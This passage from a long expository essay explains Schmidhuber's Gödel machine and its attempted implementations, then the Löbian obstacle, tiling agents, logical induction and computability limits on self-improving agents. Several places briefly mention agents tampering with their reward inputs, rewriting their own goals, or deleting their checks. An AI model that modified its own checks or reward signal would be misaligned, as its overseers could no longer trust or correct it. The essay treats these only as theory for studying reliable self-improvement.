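- Hardware axioms describe how each time step changes the memory. In one example, the number that marks the machine's place in its program goes up by one at each step, unless it would overflow or the program is about to jump elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs. For instance, total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input digits are both 1.
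- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply standard arithmetic and probability theory.
- Initial-state axioms list the digits in memory at step 1, including the whole of the initial program.
- Utility axioms define u.

Together these make up the machine's self-model, which covers every digit of the code and the effect of every instruction, far more than EURISKO's units did. But the self-model has no slot that records what a piece of code is for or how well it has worked. The machine has to deduce such things or observe them.

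The axioms describe the initial program, and they are also part of it. This looks as if it would need an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Schmidhuber points out that it doesn't, because a program can contain the means to print itself. A standard example in Lisp takes two lines:

```
((LAMBDA (X) (LIST X (LIST 'QUOTE X)))
 '(LAMBDA (X) (LIST X (LIST 'QUOTE X))))
```

The first line is a function that makes a list of two items, its input and then its input with a quotation mark in front. The second line gives the function a quoted copy of itself as input. The result is the same two lines. The text of the function appears only twice, once as code to run and once as data to copy.

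The design uses an idea from Gödel, who showed how to express statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so that a formal system could include statements about its own proofs. The Gödel machine's proofs are about the behaviour of *p*, which contains the searcher that produces those proofs.

### How the searcher builds a proof

The searcher doesn't list all possible proofs from the shortest upward. It tries out *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. A proof technique may read any part of memory, but it can write freely only to a scratch area. It has to build the proof itself with six instructions:

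| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | Adds an axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule | Applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result |
| delete-theorem | Removes a line to free memory |
| set-switchprog | Takes a piece of the scratch area as the proposed rewriting program |
| state2theorem | Reads part of memory and adds its contents as a theorem, with the time |
| check | Tests whether the last line permits the switch and, if so, starts it |

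Every line of a proof is therefore an axiom, an observation, or a valid consequence of earlier lines, and the machine needs no separate program to check the proof. A proof technique has no instruction for writing an arbitrary line, so it cannot make false entries as H59 did. This protection lasts until the first accepted rewrite, which can replace the six instructions along with the rest of the machine's code.

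The instruction state2theorem lets the machine turn observations of its own memory into theorems. This is useful because memory includes inputs from the world, and because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. But some parts of memory change while a program reads them. The pointer to the current instruction, for example, changes with every instruction, including those that read it. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested digits would stay the same while it reads them, and does nothing if they wouldn't. It also allows for its own running time. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls it at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about the contents of memory at step 7,775,555. The machine can sometimes deduce what it can't observe by analysing the code that is running, but it can't learn some facts about its present state.

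### The target theorem

A rewrite needs a proof of one particular statement, the target theorem. It concerns a single digit in memory, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. If check sets it to 1, the machine goes on to run *switchprog*. If it stays at 0, the solver and searcher continue as before. For some time t₁ in the near future, the target theorem is:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

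In words, the expected reward from t₁ onward is higher if the machine switches than if it carries on, which includes searching further. t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If t₁ is too close, *check* exits without switching. Otherwise it sets the digit, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*.

For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 point per step. A candidate rewrite would take 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and then double the solver's rate. The machine would earn 1,000 points without any rewrite and 900 × 2 = 1,800 with this one.

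That is not enough to establish the target theorem, because the searcher might find a better rewrite if it kept searching. Suppose the doubling rewrite would delete the searcher, and another rewrite, also taking 100 steps, would triple the original rate.

| Choice | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Double the rate now | 900 × 2 | 1,800 |
| Search for 200 more steps, then triple the rate | 200 × 1 + 700 × 3 | 2,300 |
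| Search for 500 more steps, then triple the rate | 500 × 1 + 400 × 3 | 1,700 |

If the searcher would find the tripling rewrite after 200 steps, the target theorem for the doubling rewrite is false and the machine should wait. If the search would take 500 steps, doubling now is better. The two choices are equally good at 450 steps.

The searcher thus has to prove something about discoveries it hasn't made. Sometimes the axioms limit how good these can be. If no solver can earn more than 2 points per step, and any rewrite of the solver takes at least 100 steps without reward, then waiting *k* steps before the rewrite yields at most *k* + 2(900 − *k*) = 1,800 − *k* points. Switching at once is better, whatever the searcher might have found by waiting.

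In other cases the rewrite preserves the searcher's options. Schmidhuber gives the example of making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. The faster searcher should find whatever the slower one would have found, only sooner, so the proof doesn't have to establish what that will be. It also doesn't have to establish the exact utility of either choice, only which is higher.

The time left also matters. With *n* steps left, the doubling rewrite earns 2(*n* − 100) points, which is more than *n* only when *n* exceeds 200. At exactly 200 the choices tie, so the machine keeps its current code. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine would accept a rewrite it has proved to be no worse than keeping its current code.

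### Why an accepted switch counts as optimal

Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal". Many search methods get stuck because they take the first improvement they find and lose the chance of a larger one. The Gödel machine avoids this because, by his optimality theorem, running the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is that the choice not to switch already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the machine could not have proved the target theorem.

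The expected reward from making a rewrite includes its effect on all later rewrites, even when it changes the searcher itself. The machine can therefore assign all the credit in advance with a single proof, which Schmidhuber's 1987 design had no convincing way to do.

However, a rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's own searcher. If the rewrite that triples the rate exists but the searcher would take 600 steps to find it, doubling the rate now is "globally optimal". A worse searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify.

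The theorem also assumes that the designer can express the goal as a formal utility function and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. Suppose that, according to the axioms, the doubling rewrite takes 100 steps, but it really takes 600. The machine proves that it will earn 1,800 points, rewrites itself, and earns 400 × 2 = 800, which is less than the 1,000 it would have earned by doing nothing. It also can't restore its old values from a stack unless its designer or the rewrite provided one.

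Schmidhuber argues that formal proof makes sense even in an uncertain world, because the axioms can include probability theory and utility is an expected value in any case. The designer doesn't have to know the distribution μ, only a set of distributions that contains it. That set can range from a single predictable world to all computable distributions. He suggests treating hardware faults the same way, with theorems that hold only with a certain probability.

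This makes the axioms easier to get right but proofs harder to find. If the axioms specify only the set, the target theorem has to hold for every distribution in it. If the set includes even one world in which the doubling rewrite backfires, the machine has no proof until it has gathered evidence against that world. A designer who narrows the set to make proofs easier runs a greater risk of leaving out the actual world.

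One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how much the axioms might need to cover. An agent has an empty fridge at 8.00 pm, and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. It can work out the details on the way. Schmidhuber says such near-future consequences should in principle be easy to prove, which may be true, but only if the agent already has reliable axioms about shops, streets and hunger.

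### How long the search takes

The optimality theorem applies only once the searcher has found a proof, and it sets no limit on how long the search will take. In the worked example, a searcher that needed 800 steps to find its proof would have only 200 left, and by then the doubling rewrite would bring no gain.

Schmidhuber gives the machine an initial search method based on Levin search, which the 1997 maze learner also used. Each proof technique has a probability, and shorter techniques are more probable. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, a technique with probability P gets 2^*i* × P steps if P is at least 1/2^*i*. In phase 3, for example, a technique with probability 1/2 gets four steps and one with probability 1/8 gets one. In phase 4, they get eight and two. The searcher erases a technique's scratch work after each attempt.

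If the right technique has probability P and needs *f* steps, this method finds the proof in roughly *f*/P steps. As the problems get harder, *f* grows but 1/P stays the same, so the search is as fast as possible in big-O notation, which ignores constant factors.

The constant can be large enough to make the search impractical. Suppose that proof techniques use 20 kinds of instruction, all equally probable, and that the right technique is 10 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. P is then about 1 in 10¹³, and the search takes about 10¹⁶ steps, or four months at a billion steps per second. If the technique is 15 instructions long, the search takes about a million years.

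The machine has ways to shorten the proof search. After one success, it can spend half its time on techniques that build on what has already worked. It can also rewrite the searcher, once it has a proof that this helps. But it has to find the first proof without either method. Schmidhuber ends his paper with the practical question of which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms, so that the initial searcher doesn't have to prove them.

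When asked whether automated theorem proving was too hard, as it seemed to be in the early 2000s, Schmidhuber answered that important results such as the four-colour theorem already relied on computer search, and that people also find some proofs hard. Neither point indicates how long it would take to prove a target theorem. These theorems are unusual and demanding because they are about a whole program running in an environment, including its future searches.

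In notes on his personal site, Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objects that assuming a searcher able to compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence. The objection is partly mistaken, since the searcher only has to compare two utilities, and its initial version is a simple loop that a programmer could write today. But Zhang is right that the searcher is the crucial part. Most of the difficulty in Schmidhuber's design is in waiting for the program to produce results rather than in writing it.

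### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine will therefore miss any improvement whose benefit its axioms cannot establish, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem. In a piece for the website Serious Science, he also says that the machine is no more powerful than an ordinary computer, since it is one with special software.

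A related worry comes from Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, any nontrivial question about what that program computes. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited life needs to answer such questions only for the few programs that concern it. That is a good reply, but it doesn't help with the running time, because proving an answer can take longer than the machine's life.

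Schmidhuber's general answer is that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing because people also improve programs without proofs. Samuel's checkers program got better because its weights won games, and Lenat's fleets won simulated battles, though nobody had proved that either would go on working.

The Gödel machine can also use this sort of evidence by running an experiment, recording the result with state2theorem, and applying the axioms of probability. Schmidhuber notes that the expected benefit of an experiment may justify changing the solver to run it. However, the machine cannot act on a promising result without proving what that result implies for the rest of its lifetime. The coding agents named after Gödel in 2025 dropped the proof requirement and relied on tests.

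### What the machine may rewrite

An accepted rewrite can change any part of the software. Schmidhuber excludes only the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. The simplest rewrite would change how the machine divides its time between the solver and the searcher. The machine might also replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, to make later proofs shorter. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first ten building itself a faster computer.

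Schmidhuber expects the machine will usually keep some kind of proof searcher and improve parts of it. But if the greatest reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, searching for proofs wastes time. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the searcher, and only repeat that action for as long as it runs.

The Gödel machine may also change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the current one. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, and a rewrite lasting 100 steps would redefine each point as a million points without changing what the solver does. The machine would score much higher under the new definition, but it would reject the rewrite because it would earn only 900 points instead of 1,000 under the old one. This rule protects the definition of utility but not its inputs, which H59 falsified in EURISKO. Whether an agent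 would interfere with its own reward signal is a separate question.

### Comparison with Hutter's fixed search

Marcus Hutter, who worked on one of Schmidhuber's research grants, devised the algorithms most similar to the Gödel machine. One of them, HSEARCH, solves precisely stated problems, such as splitting numbers into prime factors. It goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve every case of the problem within a proven time limit, while spending most of its time running the program with the lowest proven limit so far. Hutter showed that HSEARCH is almost as fast as the fastest program with such a proof, apart from a fixed amount of extra time that can be enormous.

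AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, chooses actions by weighing all the environments it considers possible. It generally needs unlimited computation. A restricted version, AIXI(t,l), considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Before its first action, it examines every proof up to a certain length to find programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs all the programs that passed and follows the one that predicts the most reward. With *l* = 100, there could be about 10³⁰ programs to run.

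The proof search is fixed in both of Hutter's practical designs. Schmidhuber argues that they will therefore always have the same constant slowdowns, which he puts at typically far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In his view, a Gödel machine could instead prove that a faster method is better and adopt it. For example, suppose the machine starts with AIXI(t,l) as its solver, in a world where pressing a lever repeatedly brings the most reward. A short proof might show that it should stop the long preparatory search and start pressing. He also criticises HSEARCH for proving that a program works on every input when the user may want the answer for only one.

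These advantages begin only with the first useful rewrite. Until then the Gödel machine also has a fixed searcher with a very large constant, and nothing guarantees that it will find a proof before its lifetime ends. Hutter's methods do come with a guarantee for problems that are large enough. Schmidhuber and a colleague later recommended combining the two approaches by using HSEARCH at the start.

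### Attempts to build one

That colleague was Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland. Their first report, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, is a short paper in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), which Schmidhuber co-edited. The two knew of no earlier full implementation. They had built a virtual machine (a program that behaves like a computer) and a language whose programs could inspect and change themselves as they ran. The solver and searcher would run on this machine, with a scheduler to divide the time between them. They described the full Gödel machine as an "ongoing effort" and reported no experiments.

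Work on the virtual machine had shown them that the original design left some things vague. The target theorem compares two values of *switchbit* but never mentions *switchprog*, the program whose effects matter. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber rewrote it with *continuations*, a standard device in languages like Lisp for representing what a program is going to do next. Their version is:

u(s, {wait until t, then run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

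The left side is the future with the rewrite, and the right side is the future without it. A continuation need not spell out every later step. If the program is about to test a condition and then do C or D, there is no point in expanding C or D before the result is known.

They also specified that the machine evaluates both futures with its present utility function, even if the rewrite would replace that function. If it used the utility function from the future state it was evaluating, it could rewrite its goal arbitrarily. However, it has to take its model of the environment from the future state, because it will have learnt more by then.

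The "family" in the title refers to different ways of finding the proof. One builds up theorems from the axioms until a target theorem appears, as in the 2003 design. The other starts with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimisation that ordinary compilers use, and simulates the machine with and without it on a copy of the machine's memory until it can show which is better or the deadline passes.

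Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is "always harmless". They argue that although the searcher might use half the computing time at first, a computer twice as fast would make up for that. This holds only if we ignore the cost of the faster computer, since the original program would also have run twice as fast on it. They do warn that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine toward a poor program.

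In 2012 they published a chapter called *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* in the book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. The book's contents list shows that much of the chapter concerns self-inspection. One part covers nested "meta-circular evaluators", interpreters written in the language they interpret, like McCarthy's *eval*. The 2011 paper had already explained that a program running inside two such interpreters can access everything about itself without special hardware, though slowly. Another part is titled "A Functional Self-Reflective System", and no part's title mentions experiments. In the book's *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel describe the chapter's subject as a formal model that is theoretically optimal under certain assumptions.

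### What ran

By the time of his interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink had a working system called Sleight. It translated programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, into its own code and ran them on a virtual machine. A running program could read and change its own source code, variables and list of unfinished routines, as well as those of other programs running beside it.

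The machine could also choose when to modify itself. Steunebrink contrasted this with a machine that may adjust itself only at 2.00 am, roughly as the library catalogue did. Sleight divided all work into tiny blocks and allowed an inspection between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an average desktop computer. It normally paused a program during inspection so that the data didn't change. A program could also inspect itself while it kept running, but then each inspection changed what it was inspecting.

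Earlier languages of this type relied on a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter runs inside another, in theory without end. A program moves up a level to change the rules it runs under. Sleight instead used one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". To move up a level, it took a state off the stack and ran it, which had the same effect as a tower but required no nesting.

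A program in Sleight could easily cripple itself but, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser, could not crash the virtual machine, a protection that EURISKO lacked.

Steunebrink thought the problem of inspecting and changing running code was solved. He was still working on describing Sleight's rules of operation inside a program running on Sleight. This description would serve as the hardware axioms. He also wanted to see how well existing theorem provers worked on proofs about a running program that contained the prover. Such provers usually rely on the facts staying the same during a proof. He mentioned Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as a possible theoretical obstacle.

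Sleight gave a program a model of itself and a way to change itself, but the acceptance test that defines a Gödel machine was still missing. Without that test, nothing ensures that a program able to inspect and alter all of itself will make good changes, just as nothing ensured it for H12′. Neither the 2011 paper nor the 2013 interview reports any rewrite that a machine made because it had proved a target theorem.

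### AERA

Steunebrink was also working on AERA, a system with a quite different approach to self-modification. He belonged to HumanObs, a European project that had also partly funded the 2011 Gödel machine paper. There he worked with Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Eric Nivel, the main developer of Replicode, the programming platform AERA runs on. Thórisson argued that people cannot build a complex intelligent system by hand. In Wang and Goertzel's summary, he wanted systems that organise themselves and generate their own code, starting from a "seed" that the designer supplies.

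Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the team had implemented AERA and that it met the requirements for stable growth. He also called it very much a work in progress, with papers still in preparation. He gave no results and didn't explain how AERA chose which new code to keep, so the interview is not evidence that AERA's growth was stable.

It does explain why he worked on both. He was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program an ultimate algorithm such as a Gödel machine, start it, and sit back. He thought developers might have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, testing it now and then as schools test children, and correcting it where necessary. That would bring back a person in something like Lenat's role, which the Gödel machine was meant to eliminate.

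Nine years later, Steunebrink and Nivel were still looking for ways for a system to reason about its own parts. With Swan, they outlined the principles of Holon, a system that combines logical and numerical inference (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022). They required Holon to be able to determine whether combining parts would preserve a desired property. This is more modest than proving a target theorem, which has to compare everything the machine could do in its remaining lifetime.

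## What a system can prove about its own successor

Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle to a working Gödel machine. The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Because of this limit, an agent that builds a successor only after proving that all the successor's actions will be acceptable seems unable to approve one that reasons as well as it does, even an exact copy of itself.

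Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work at two Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013.

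### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. Gödel's method lets T express statements about its own proofs. The formula □φ expresses "T proves φ" in T's language, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, and T ⊬ φ means that it doesn't.

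Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Löb's theorem is more general:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

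The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three properties of T. Whenever T proves something, T can also prove that it does. T can prove that this holds in general (□φ → □□φ). And T can prove that its theorems follow from one another in the usual way: □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Gödel's method of self-reference then supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. T can now prove each of these lines:

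| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Definition of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | T proves line 1 and can reason about its proofs |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | T can prove that it proves things |
| 4 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → φ | Line 4 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 6 | ψ | Line 5 is what ψ means |
| 7 | □ψ | T has just proved ψ |
| 8 | φ | Lines 5 and 7 |

The argument uses arithmetic only to construct ψ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same three properties, with "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ" in place of □φ. These logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that an agent never believes a contradiction. Löb's theorem makes them inconsistent once they include self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

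### Three generations of agents

Suppose an agent controls a water tank and must never let it overflow. It takes an action *b* only if it can prove Safe(*b*), the statement that the tank will never overflow if it takes *b*. It is deciding whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule, using proofs in T.

The agent knows that the successor will do *b* only if □Safe(*b*). To approve the successor, it needs the further step

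□Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*)

for every action the successor might take. If the agent also reasons in T, Löb's theorem applies. T can prove this step for every *b* only if T already proves that every *b* is safe, including opening the inlet and leaving it open. So either T proves falsehoods or the agent can't approve the successor.

The agent could avoid this by checking each of the successor's proofs itself, but then the successor would only be an assistant. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions this option, along with forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. To build an independent successor, the agent must approve judgments the successor hasn't yet made.

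An agent with a stronger theory can give that approval. Let PA₁ be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ. Let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the axiom "if PA₁ proves φ, then φ" for each φ.

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Second | PA₁ | PA |
| Third | PA | Only something weaker than PA |

The third agent might want to replace itself with a copy whose only difference is a faster routine for reading the water level. It can't approve the copy, because the copy would act on proofs in PA. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. The second agent can prove that PA is consistent but the third can't, so the third can't take an action whose safety depends on that fact. Starting with PA₁₀₀₀ would only delay this loss.

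Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. For any fixed limit, T can check every proof up to that length and so establish that φ is true if it has a proof within the limit, but T is then doing the successor's work in advance. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that restricts when a single argument can cover all large limits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the theorem under a weaker assumption about how efficiently T can check its own proofs.

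The bounded theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player is a copy of a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. A short proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. This doesn't help the tank, because a proof that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

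### Ways to keep the theory from weakening

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an endless line of agents to approve one another without falling below a chosen strength.

One construction numbers all possible proofs in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. The *n*th agent uses a theory Tₙ, which is PA plus one extra axiom. The axiom is roughly that if proof number *x* is the first in ZF to reach a contradiction, then PA with *x* − *n* extra layers of trust is consistent. If *x* were 1,000,000, the first agent would have 999,999 layers, the second 999,998, and so on. But if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, there is no such *x* to count down from.

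Each theory can prove that the next is consistent. If ZF is consistent, so is the next theory, because ZF can prove all its axioms. If ZF is inconsistent, the present theory has one more layer than the next and can prove it consistent. Consistency is enough to ensure that a proved claim such as "this program never lets the simulated tank overflow" is true, because PA could verify any overflow and so contradict a false claim. The construction shows that the weakening isn't inevitable, but the agents' trust in each other has little to do with how well they reason.

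The other method, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory, with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. An agent may rely on a successor's proof only if κ is above 0, and must replace κ with κ − 1 in the conclusion. Suppose the successor will act only if it proves that the tank will be safe for κ steps. Its predecessor can conclude only that the tank will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. But the predecessor has also checked the step before the handover, which brings the total back to κ. It has therefore proved about its own action what the successor will have to prove, so the pattern can repeat. Because κ is always finite, no agent proves that the tank will be safe forever.

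*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* offers a different remedy, which separates truth from "assertibility", meaning roughly that the system has adequate grounds to assert something. A theory can then affirm that its own theorems are assertible. However, it can't always infer φ from "φ is assertible", so an agent that approves its successor on these grounds has shown something weaker than the safety of the successor's actions.

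### The button nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too much can fail in the opposite way. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered agents whose future versions are an ordinary part of the environment. Most models of rational action leave this out. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such models place the agent outside its environment, where it does not need to reason about its own parts.

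In the procrastination paradox, an agent must press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. On Monday it reasons that its Tuesday version will act only after proving that the button will eventually be pressed. If it assumes that whatever its theory proves is true, it can conclude that the button will be pressed even if it does nothing today. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, and so on, so the button is never pressed even though the agent proves every day that it will be.

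With κ, the agent can't put off pressing the button like this. If it has to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps, the proof must also work when κ is 0, and then the agent can't rely on a successor. It has to press the button at once, which is safe but also rules out harmless delays.

Fallenstein and Soares set out the wider problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do. An agent that could predict every action of a more capable successor would already be as capable, so an agent has to reason about such a successor in general terms, for example from the rule by which the successor accepts actions. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists Vingean reflection alongside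 decision theory and logical uncertainty as a problem in designing highly reliable agents.

One architecture in the 2015 paper has an unverified part that suggests actions, each with a proof, and a small verifier that checks the proofs and decides whether to act. This resembles the Gödel machine's search for a *switchprog* and a proof. The suggesting part can be arbitrarily complex, because a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect. The obstacle returns when the system tries to replace the verifier, and the paper clarifies this problem without fully solving it. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but thought that acting on proofs was the best available model of trust in a more capable successor.

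### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem applies to proof, so an agent might avoid the obstacle if it thinks its successor is very probably right but doesn't claim to have proved it.

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, gives each sentence a probability P. Some of these sentences are about P itself. The main condition is that P knows its own values to any desired precision:

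If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

A sentence G that means "the probability of G is below ½" shows why the precision cannot be exact. If P(G) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above ½, P would assign probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) is exactly ½. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer limits around ½, but only probability ½ to the claim that P(G) is below ½, because that claim is G.

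Christiano and his co-authors proved that such a P exists, but their proof gives no way to compute one. Knowing its own probabilities also does not necessarily give an agent good reason to act on its successor's. Fallenstein showed in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) that an agent using this scheme can still put off pressing the button forever.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, supplies an algorithm that treats probabilities as market prices for mathematical statements. A statement that turns out to have a proof pays 1, and traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For instance, if nobody has computed a distant digit of π, the price of "it is a 7" should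 settle near 10 per cent, because a trader could profit from a persistently different price.

The algorithm comes to trust its later beliefs in roughly the sense the tiling agents needed. Conditional on its probability for φ next month being above 70 per cent, its current probability for φ should be at least about 70 per cent. It also becomes nearly certain that PA has no contradiction with a proof of up to *n* symbols, for any *n* it can specify in a given period. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this confidence, because it limits only what a theory can prove.

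This self-trust is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so it is not certain at any particular date. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The guarantees apply to a later stage of the same algorithm, which only forms beliefs, whereas a successor may have different code and also takes actions.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. He did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch some such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

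### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

The Gödel machine seems at first to avoid the obstacle without using anything of this kind. Its target theorem compares expected reward with and without a rewrite, and does not address whether the machine's logic is sound. Once the machine has proved that theorem, it switches to the rewrite without also proving that its proofs are true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accordingly treats it as a utility maximiser that requires a proof instead of a calculation, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are not utility maximisers.

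Some rewrites clearly need no self-trust. The rewrite that doubles the solver's rate needs none if the axioms limit how much reward any solver can earn. The machine can also approve a rewrite that deletes the searcher if the new solver's reward is easy enough to calculate.

Rewrites that improve the searcher are harder. A faster searcher, as in Schmidhuber's example, is an advantage only if the rewrites it finds sooner are good. The machine can establish that each rewrite will come with a proof that it raises expected reward. But to conclude that the rewrite will in fact raise expected reward, the machine has to assume that its own future proofs are true, a step Löb's theorem blocks.

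Suppose the solver scores 1 point per step, and a faster searcher would install the next rewrite 100 steps earlier. The machine gains 100 points if that rewrite doubles the scoring rate, but loses 100 if the proof is false and the rewrite reduces the rate to zero. The machine would use the same logic with either searcher, but uncertainty about that logic still affects the choice between them, because the faster searcher would also install a bad rewrite sooner.

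This problem has partial solutions. The designer could add, as further axioms, that whatever the original axioms prove is true, but the machine could then trust only a successor that used the original axioms, as PA₁ trusts PA. The machine might find a proof about a particular later rewrite that makes general trust unnecessary. It could also rely on axioms about how often rewrites of a certain type have helped, if the designer had grounds for them.

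The obstacle threatens the open-ended improvement of a Gödel machine's proof searcher, which was Schmidhuber's main advantage over Hutter's fixed search, but it doesn't prevent the machine from improving its solver. No working example exists to settle the question.

### Limits that rewriting cannot remove

Programs are limited in what they can compute as well as in what they can prove. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, explains why a program can't get past this limit by rewriting itself, however many times it does so.

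An ordinary, fixed program can take a self-modifying system's solver, memory, tests, and improvement code as data and simulate the system step by step, including the steps in which it changes itself. If the changing system could decide which programs stop, the fixed simulator could too, and Turing showed that this is impossible. This holds no matter how many times the system rewrites itself or how many levels of improvers improve other improvers. The argument covers the Gödel machine because the simulator can run both the proof searcher and any *switchprog* the machine installs.

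The word "relative" refers to outside help. A system that can consult a database or a teacher may be able to answer questions it couldn't answer alone, so Lu counts those answers as a resource. Even by modifying itself, a system can't decide which programs using the same resource will stop. A fixed file of answers doesn't remove this limit, however the system obtained it, because a programmer could have included the file in the original code.

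These results do not limit practical improvement. In Lu's example, a system answers questions with a slow but correct procedure and stores the answers in a growing table. It can keep getting faster at more and more questions, even though it can't answer any that the slow procedure couldn't.

The difference between reaching the right answer and knowing that it is final is more relevant to an acceptance test. Suppose a system starts with the answer "this program never stops", runs the program, and changes its answer if the program stops. It will change its answer at most once and end up with the right one in every case. But no general method can tell when "never stops" is final.

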